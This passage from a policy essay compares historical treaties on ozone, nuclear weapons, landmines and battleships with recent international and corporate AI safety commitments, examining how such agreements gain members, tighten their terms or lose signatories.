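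Full membership in the Montreal Protocol didn't prevent cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019), writing in *Nature*, traced 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. They used air samples from South Korea and Japan, so they didn't need China's permission. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

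### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 included the two most powerful rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, from the start. They did most of the drafting, and Britain joined them. The three could keep their nuclear weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Other members promised never to acquire any, and could expect help with civilian nuclear power in return.

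France and China already had the bomb and stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. Most other countries joined sooner, and the treaty now has about 190 members. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Political changes led several important holdouts to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991, as apartheid and the Cold War were ending. Argentina and Brazil joined in the 1990s, after civilian governments had replaced military ones and ended the countries' secret nuclear work. The treaty gave these countries a way to prove that they had changed, but it probably didn't cause the change.

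In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. That difference alone is weak evidence that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty worked, because Kennedy was guessing and many members may never have wanted a bomb. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for which countries chose to join, and still found that joining made a country less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

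Staying out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limited India's access to nuclear imports, but not permanently. After India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, the main exporting countries formed a group to restrict nuclear sales. The group exempted India in 2008, although India had neither joined the treaty nor given up its weapons. A powerful outsider might conclude that it can wait until members want its business.

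### Landmines

The Mine Ban Treaty is the best historical case for going ahead without the great powers. It bans mines that a person can set off by stepping on them. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it in Ottawa, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Membership reached 166 in 2025, but those three countries had still not joined.

Countries that stayed out of the treaty still changed their behaviour. More than 50 countries once made these mines, and about 40 have stopped, including Egypt and Israel, which never joined. Legal exports almost ended. In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), Adam Bower argued that the treaty had changed what even powerful non-members considered acceptable.

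But the treaty can't explain all of this. The United States suspended its exports in 1992, Russia in 1994 and China in 1996, all before the treaty existed. The campaign that produced the treaty probably also helped bring them about. The treaty may have done more to make the suspensions last, though they were still easy to drop, as the United States showed in November 2024 when it agreed to send mines to Ukraine.

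Russia's invasion of Ukraine, in which it used mines on a huge scale, led five countries to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave six months' notice in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack and didn't want to give up a weapon that Russia had kept. The last withdrawal took effect in February 2026. The treaty's rules prevented Ukraine from leaving during a war, so it announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty doesn't provide for suspension. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in.

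The treaty worked for nearly three decades with Russia outside it, and most members still belong. The countries that left were the ones with the most to fear from a state outside it. In AI, the equivalent would be a developer that keeps its promise for years and then abandons it when a careless rival gets close.

### Battleships

The five main naval powers, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, which limited the total tonnage of each country's battleships. For every five tons the United States and Britain could each have, Japan could have three, and France and Italy could each have 1.75. Soviet Russia and Germany were outside the treaty, though the 1919 peace treaty already limited Germany's navy.

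Signatories scrapped dozens of old and unfinished ships and built almost no new battleships for a decade. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit how many a country could build, so navies instead built many cruisers close to that size.

In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well, but France and Italy rejected those limits. The new treaty exempted most warships under 600 tons. Japan then put so many weapons on its small torpedo boats that one, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in 1934.

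This displacement happened among the signatories, whereas the usual worry is about outsiders. AI developers could do the same if an agreement limited only one kind of work. Under a cap on pretraining alone, for example, they could spend more on reinforcement learning.

Many Japanese naval officers resented their smaller share. Japan gave two years' notice of withdrawal in December 1934 and was free of the limits at the end of 1936. By then the United States, Britain and France had signed a replacement treaty that limited battleship guns to 14 inches but allowed 16 inches if Japan refused the lower limit, which it did. In 1937 Japan secretly began building the *Yamato*, a ship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The other three suspected that Japan was building bigger ships, and in 1938 they raised their limit from 35,000 tons to 45,000.

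Anthropic's promise to match its most careful competitors similarly depends on its rivals. The naval powers' experience shows that such a promise can fail gradually. It is also hard to respond proportionately to what a rival keeps secret, since the three governments underestimated the *Yamato*'s displacement by nearly 20,000 tons.

### What AI has in common with them

The table compares conditions that might help an agreement grow or last. The entries are rough judgements, and the last column combines several quite different activities.

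| Condition | Ozone | Nuclear weapons | Landmines | Battleships | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others can see violations | Yes, in the air | Tests, but not always preparations | Use, but not always stockpiles | Number of ships, but not always their size | Data centres, but not what runs in them |
| Good substitute | Yes | For some, an ally's protection | Other weapons, less cheap | No | For most customers, but not for winning a race |
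| Few suppliers | Yes | Yes, at first | No | Yes | For advanced chips, but not for copies of open-weight models |
| Shared interest in avoiding accidents | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong for some accidents |
| Time a rival needs to catch up | Years | Years | Little | Years | Often months |

AI has only a partial equivalent of the substitute that helped most with ozone. A company that wants help with its accounts loses almost nothing by using a model with good safeguards, just as a family lost little by buying a CFC-free refrigerator. But a government that wants the most powerful AI in the world has no safer product to buy instead.

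A few countries control the supply of advanced chips. Members of an agreement could use that control as the ozone treaty's members used trade, but they may not have it for long. Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and that China had ordered few of them while trying to develop its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought China was probably many years behind, though he has an interest in presenting the American restrictions as effective.

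China can also retaliate by withholding materials that chipmakers use. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that the suspension was due to expire in late November. India had no comparable leverage over its nuclear suppliers in 1974.

AI differs most from the older cases in how fast it develops. The ozone treaty took more than 15 months to come into force, and China and France took 24 years to join the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months. An AI agreement that grew as quickly as the most successful environmental treaty would still have important outsiders through many generations of models.

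Agreements also differ in how much notice a party must give before leaving. The naval powers had to give two years' notice before withdrawing, which gave the others time to start building ships of their own. The Paris Call has no notice period, and Anthropic's unconditional promise to pause ended as soon as the company published a new policy. Even 60 days' notice would give other signatories and governments some time to respond.

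These conditions suggest that membership will grow more easily for some promises than others. Every government wants to avoid an accident that spreads across borders, and a country can share a warning without losing its lead. An agreement on incident reports could therefore grow much as the ozone treaty did. Limits on how quickly developers build more capable models look more like the limits on battleships, because each government would worry about what the others were building in secret.

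### The treaties that people remember

Examples like these four are a biased sample, because people remember treaties that succeeded or collapsed dramatically and mostly forget negotiations that produced nothing. The Washington treaty is much better known than the Geneva conference of 1927, where the United States, Britain and Japan tried and failed to limit cruisers.

Suppose 100 attempts at an agreement produce 40 partial ones, of which 10 grow to include nearly everyone and 30 stall. A historian who knows about all 10 successes but only 10 of the stalled agreements would conclude that half of partial agreements grow. The true share is a quarter, and only a tenth of all attempts led to a large agreement.

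A systematic review is a better guide than a few famous cases. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues combined the results of 224 studies. Trade and finance treaties usually worked, but those on the environment, human rights and security mostly did not. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to improve results, which is discouraging for AI agreements without penalties. The review could include only treaties that states had concluded and researchers had chosen to study.

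The record of AI negotiations is also biased, because companies that sign are named publicly but those that decline rarely announce it. In a rare account of a failed approach, Singer reports that the organisers of the Seoul commitments contacted Chinese companies before the summit. He doesn't think their absence necessarily meant a lack of interest, but the companies' reasons are not public.

### More members and stronger promises

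AI agreements have gained members since 2023, but an agreement can gain members without adding requirements. The next table shows growth in membership and growth in requirements separately.

| Agreement | At launch | Later membership | Later promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 7 companies | 16 by July 2024 | Unchanged |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies | 20 by late 2025 | Text unchanged, though some companies weakened their own policies |
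| Chinese AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | 17 companies | 5 more in July 2025 | New language on misuse in frontier fields |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | 21 countries in one count a day later | Unchanged |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 countries and 10 companies on Canada's list | 9 countries and 9 companies on the Dutch list | No stricter text announced |

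Four more companies later signed the Seoul commitments, increasing membership by a quarter: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax. By late 2025, Nvidia and Magic had each published a safety framework, as the commitments required, but 01.AI and MiniMax had not, so the number of companies keeping this promise grew by less than a quarter.

The growth in signatories to governments' declarations has also been misleading. The 2025 Paris summit statement had about twice as many signatories as the Bletchley Declaration, but the United States and Britain, which had signed the earlier declaration, did not sign it.

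The network of AI safety institutes that ten countries and the EU agreed to form in Seoul still exists, and the Paris Call, as published by the Government of the Netherlands, recognises its role in making test results easier to compare. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, without the word "safety". Governments that dislike talk of safety may be more willing to stay in a network that concentrates on measurement.

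### What Chinese companies promised one another

The Chinese commitments are the only ones in the table that gained both members and promises. The 17 original signatories included Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. They promised to assess their models' safety before release and to keep testing them afterwards, according to Zhang and colleagues. They also promised procedures for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

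Signatories updated the text at the World AI Conference in July 2025, and five companies joined for the first time. The new version asks companies to do more to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues think this phrase may refer to catastrophic misuse, but it is vague enough for a company to read it more narrowly.

The Chinese commitments still lacked the Seoul commitments' emphasis on what a company must do when a model becomes too dangerous. In the same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that would fill this gap. It sets "yellow lines", early warnings that call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines", which can lead to restrictions on developing or releasing a model. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. But the two organisations offered it as an example for developers to follow,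 so its publication doesn't mean DeepSeek or Alibaba accepted its limits.

Chinese developers also face binding rules at home. Since August 2023, providers of many public AI services have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues note that these rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. They want regulators to require developers to test for catastrophic risks and publish safety frameworks. A Chinese developer outside Western agreements may therefore face more legal supervision than a signatory, although for different dangers.

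Singer hoped that the domestic commitments would lead more Chinese companies to join the international ones. He pointed out that China often starts its own version of an international effort before joining it. For example, it launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration. He saw the Paris summit of February 2025 as an opportunity for companies to join the international commitments.

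As of June 2026, neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had signed the Seoul commitments. China's separate commitments could lead to a shared agreement, or companies could say that they have already made their promises and don't need one. Two separate agreements with matching tests would still reduce risk more than one agreement that its members ignored.

### Declarations that start new lists

The Call for Control is open to more leaders, but there is little sign that it has grown. On 21 September, the President of the Republic of Finland listed 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21. Another country may have joined in between, or somebody may have counted Finland's president and prime minister separately.

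The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) named six notable absentees from the Call: the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. France organised the Paris Call seven weeks later, and the Dutch list also includes Britain and Japan among its signatories. If that list is right, half of the absentees signed a different declaration on AI safety within two months.

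The Élysée's version of the Paris Call lists the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control among the efforts that prepared the way for it. It goes further in adding companies, which were not parties to the Call for Control, and promises from developers about disclosure and shutdown.

But 15 of the 20 countries that endorsed the Call for Control, including Germany, Australia and Singapore, are on neither list of signatories to the newer Paris text. Of the six countries on Canada's list, five had already endorsed the Call (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway), and only France was new.

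The ozone treaty grew by keeping its members while it tightened its rules. AI diplomats have instead tended to write a new declaration each time and collect signatures again. This lets a willing group move quickly, but it also lets a country support one declaration and skip the next without having to announce that it has left. Counting the signatories of all the declarations together therefore overstates how many governments have agreed to the latest promises.

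### Washington and Beijing

The two most important states missing from these declarations are talking to each other. Their talks could lead to a wider agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, set up a hotline five years before they completed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But many other rivals have set up hotlines without agreeing on much else.

The AI channel was part of a broader attempt to prevent crises. In September, the United States and China also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, thought the emphasis on regular contact between officials could make relations less dependent on the two presidents.

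Before the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Such an exchange would have brought the two governments closer to what the Call for Control asks of companies. According to the Chinese account of the summit, there would be more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times reported no major breakthrough. There is no public evidence that the governments exchanged methods for testing models.

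The reported agreement on military AI may be stronger than an earlier one. Singer notes that President Biden and Xi had agreed that a human should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. After Shenzhen, Bessent described a wider commitment, but inconsistently. In the same interview, he spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes and in every "major military operation". The second version would leave smaller operations to machines. Neither version would restrict how a company trains or releases a model.

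Three days before Trump and Xi met, the American government tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips through data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent insisted the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, but also said American laboratories must keep their lead. Japan accepted a smaller navy for 14 years before it rejected the arrangement, and China could come to see an AI agreement that preserves an American lead the same way.

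The American lead may also make the talks possible. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said that Trump's confidence in that lead gives him more freedom to approve the talks. If Chan is right, American interest could fade as China catches up. He called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

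A shared definition of an AI incident would be a more modest step, and officials could build on existing rules and guidelines. Zhang and colleagues describe Chinese guidelines that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. California's SB 53 requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU Code sets a two-day limit for reporting incidents that seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure. Trump and Xi will have another chance to agree on a definition at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are due to meet in mid-December.
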